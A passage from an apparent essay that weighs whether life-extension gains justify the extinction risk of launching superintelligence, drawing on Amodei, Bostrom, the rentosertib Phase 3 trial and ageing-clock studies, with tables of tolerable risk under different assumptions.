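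By 2026 Amodei was more worried about regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He wants agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, and to develop surrogate endpoints, measurements that can stand in for slow outcomes such as death. He considers these endpoints particularly important for ageing.

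Regulators have good reason to be careful. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that a prediction from a sophisticated model is not evidence that a drug will help patients. But it also argues that the US Food and Drug Administration should work out much faster when it can trust a model for a particular decision.

### Rentosertib

The AI-designed drug furthest along in testing is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the drug.

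The trial is conventional. According to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 320 patients will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico expects initial results by December 2029 and approval by September 2030, so patients are about four years from getting the drug even if all goes well. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, said that AI had cut the time to find a drug candidate to between 9 and 18 months, but that development after that moves at the usual pace.

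Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019. If regulators approve the drug on schedule, the whole process will have taken nearly 11 years, one to four years less than the range OpenAI gives as usual. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the one needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the best dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity. If the Phase 3 trial confirms the benefit, it will be good evidence that AI can help find useful drugs, but not much evidence about whether anyone can live to 150.

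### Results on ageing itself

Zhavoronkov ultimately wants to treat ageing, and Insilico has looked for signs that rentosertib affects it. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* describes an analysis of blood from 42 patients in the earlier trial. The researchers used six "ageing clocks", formulas that estimate biological age, here from blood proteins. The largest effect came after four weeks in patients taking 30 milligrams twice a day. On the clocks that estimate age in years, their estimated age was 2.7 to 3.5 years lower than expected.

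The patients were ill, so a drug that treats damaged lungs could have changed the same proteins without slowing ageing anywhere else. In the peer-review file for *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026), the researchers reply that changes in lung function and biological age were only weakly related, so healthier lungs don't fully explain the result. But with only about ten patients in each group, a weak relationship is hard to interpret. One referee noted that many of the clocks had moved back towards their starting values by week 12. The researchers agreed to present the findings as hypotheses for further study.

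A Japanese trial avoids part of this problem because its participants were relatively healthy older people. JST's *Four-month oral administration of PAI-1 inhibitor* (2026) reports that their biological age fell by an average of two to three years after four months on a different drug. But a younger score on an ageing clock doesn't necessarily mean a longer life. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* explains that nobody has properly connected the clocks to the mechanisms of ageing, so a clock might overstate or understate a treatment's effect.

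If a single treatment took three years off someone's biological age, it would add roughly three years to her life. If she had 40 years left and valued later years as much as earlier ones, that gain would justify at most a 7% extinction risk. To reach 1,400 years, she would need treatments that repeatedly restored her body to a youthful state, and no human trial has shown anything like that.

Treatments to extend life have worked much better in mice than in people. *Geroscience* (2025) reports that mice on restricted diets live 10% to 40% longer on average, and that the drug rapamycin increased median lifespan by 249 days in females and 154 in males. In people with obesity and diabetes, restricting calories cut deaths by 15%. If everyone had that reduction for life, people would live a little under two years longer. A drug related to rapamycin improved older people's response to the flu vaccine.

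Larger effects in people may exist, but most current trials are too small and short to detect them. *Bench to bedside* lists several trials of rapamycin, including one giving a single dose to ten young men, one treating 72 older adults for six weeks, and one treating 50 people with gum disease for eight weeks. These trials measure outcomes such as side effects and gum health, not how long people live.

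The evidence in 2026 therefore supports a fairly high probability that AI will speed up the search for drugs, but it provides hardly any basis for choosing between a q of 1% and a q of 50%. For a person without impatience, the cutoff is 25% if q is 1% and 94% if q is 50%.

### Whether the treatments would come in time

In Bostrom's models, death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. In practice, researchers would first have to develop and test the treatments and get them to billions of people. The table shows what happens if everyone bears the extinction risk at launch but the treatments arrive later. It uses the more realistic rising death rate and assumes the treatments are certain to work.

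| Years from launch to treatment | People now alive who live to get it | Cutoff with no impatience | Cutoff with 3% impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 31% |
| 20 | 76% | 96% | 24% |
| 30 | 60% | 95% | 17% |
| 40 | 45% | 94% | 11% |

Most people now alive would live to get a treatment that reached everyone within about 36 years. That schedule could be met even with today's slow trials, if researchers find something that works. A delay hardly changes the tolerable risk for a patient person, who would still place a very high value on a 60% chance of another 1,400 years. For an impatient person, a 30-year delay cuts the tolerable risk by more than half.

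Distribution could add delays in poor countries. Amodei notes that the world has usually been good at getting successful medicines to people, but he treats equal access as a separate problem. A treatment that requires repeated care in a specialist clinic would presumably spread much more slowly than a pill.

### Medicine without superintelligence

So far the comparison has been between superintelligence and the 40 years people could expect without it. But ordinary research, or AI that is good at biology and much less capable elsewhere, might also lengthen lives. If so, the benefit of superintelligence is only what it adds to those gains.

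Let a be the chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence. The cutoff is then

p* = 1 − (40 + 1,360a)/(40 + 1,360q)

If q is 50%, the results are:

| Chance of 1,400 years without superintelligence | Cutoff with no impatience | Cutoff with 3% impatience |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 23% |
| 10% | 76% | 18% |
| 25% | 47% | 11% |
| 40% | 19% | 5% |

The risk a patient person should accept depends mostly on the ratio between her chances of a very long life with and without superintelligence, once both are above a few percent. If superintelligence doubled her chance, she should accept a risk of a little under 50%, whether the chance rose from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Optimism about medicine in general is therefore an argument for superintelligence only if superintelligence would improve the odds a lot.

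The table doesn't account for the possibility that treatments would arrive later without superintelligence. A delay would matter much more to the old than to the young. Suppose superintelligence would produce the treatments immediately and narrower AI would produce the same ones 30 years later. At rich-country death rates, 89% of today's 30-year-olds would still be alive by then, as would 76% of 40-year-olds, 21% of 60-year-olds and almost no 80-year-olds. People who cared only about living long enough to be treated should accept an extinction risk of at most 11% at age 30, 24% at 40 and 79% at 60. If narrower AI were only half as likely as superintelligence to produce the treatments, the limit for 30-year-olds would rise to about 55%.

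So narrower AI is a serious alternative for someone aged 30 or 40, but it offers little to their grandparents. It also carries some risk, since it could help someone design a virus.

Amodei's argument can support either view on whether longer lives require superintelligence. He describes an AI that does everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments, which sounds much more like a general intelligence than a specialised tool. But he forecasts that AI would deliver what human biologists would otherwise have achieved over the next 50 to 100 years. If he is right about what those biologists could achieve, some of today's children might live long enough to benefit without superintelligence.

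The sceptics' points about trials and data also weaken the case for superintelligence in particular. Superintelligence could help enormously if the main obstacle is a lack of good ideas, but it would face much the same delay as narrower AI if the main obstacle is the time needed to test drugs on people.

### If people stopped dying while they waited

Bostrom agrees that an effective anti-ageing treatment before launch could justify a much longer wait. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching. The first five years would carry the usual risk of death and the next 45 only a tenth of it, so the whole wait would carry less risk of death than ten years does now.

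He also models a medical breakthrough that arrives with AGI and does as much for lifespan as superintelligence would, the case that gave the 18-year pause mentioned earlier. The table adds other levels of risk and a lower rate of impatience:

| Extinction risk when AGI arrives | Ordinary death rate, 3% impatience | Death rate falls, 3% impatience | Death rate falls, 1.5% impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
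| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

At 3% impatience, the pauses change surprisingly little when the risk is low. Bostrom attributes this partly to the early safety windfall and partly to impatience. When the risk starts at 50%, the longer waits reduce the risk at launch from 26% with the ordinary death rate to 20% with the lower one, and to 17% if people are also less impatient.

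People in this scenario can live longer without superintelligence. Their reason to launch it is a better quality of life, which Bostrom assumes would double. Without that improvement, no extinction risk would be worth taking. Even with it, the highest extinction risk worth accepting in his simplest model, where the choice is to launch now or never, falls from 98.6% to 50%.

Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall much quickly before superintelligence is launched, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach people around the world. That is reasonable, but treatments invented by a superintelligence would face some of the same delays, which his models leave out. He also doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is without superintelligence. In his main results he assumes that ordinary medicine doesn't improve, although he varies the speed of safety research in great detail.

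### Evidence that would change the odds

The most useful evidence would come from trials in healthy older people that measured their health as well as their clock scores. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* recommends tracking frailty, physical and mental function, and how long people live without disability. The case for a high q would be much stronger if people whose clock scores improved also became less frail and died at a lower rate, and if repeated treatment kept working. If their scores improved but they fell ill at the usual rate, the case would be weaker, and researchers would lose a promising way to test anti-ageing drugs quickly.

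A single success for rentosertib would be weak evidence that AI can improve medicine. The evidence would be stronger if AI-designed drugs as a group succeeded in trials far more often than the usual one in ten.

Whether lengthening people's lives requires superintelligence depends partly on where the delays occur. If narrower AI produces more promising drugs than hospitals can test, faster trials will probably save more lives than a more intelligent system would. If trials become much faster and researchers still can't find anything that slows ageing, superintelligence might help much more.
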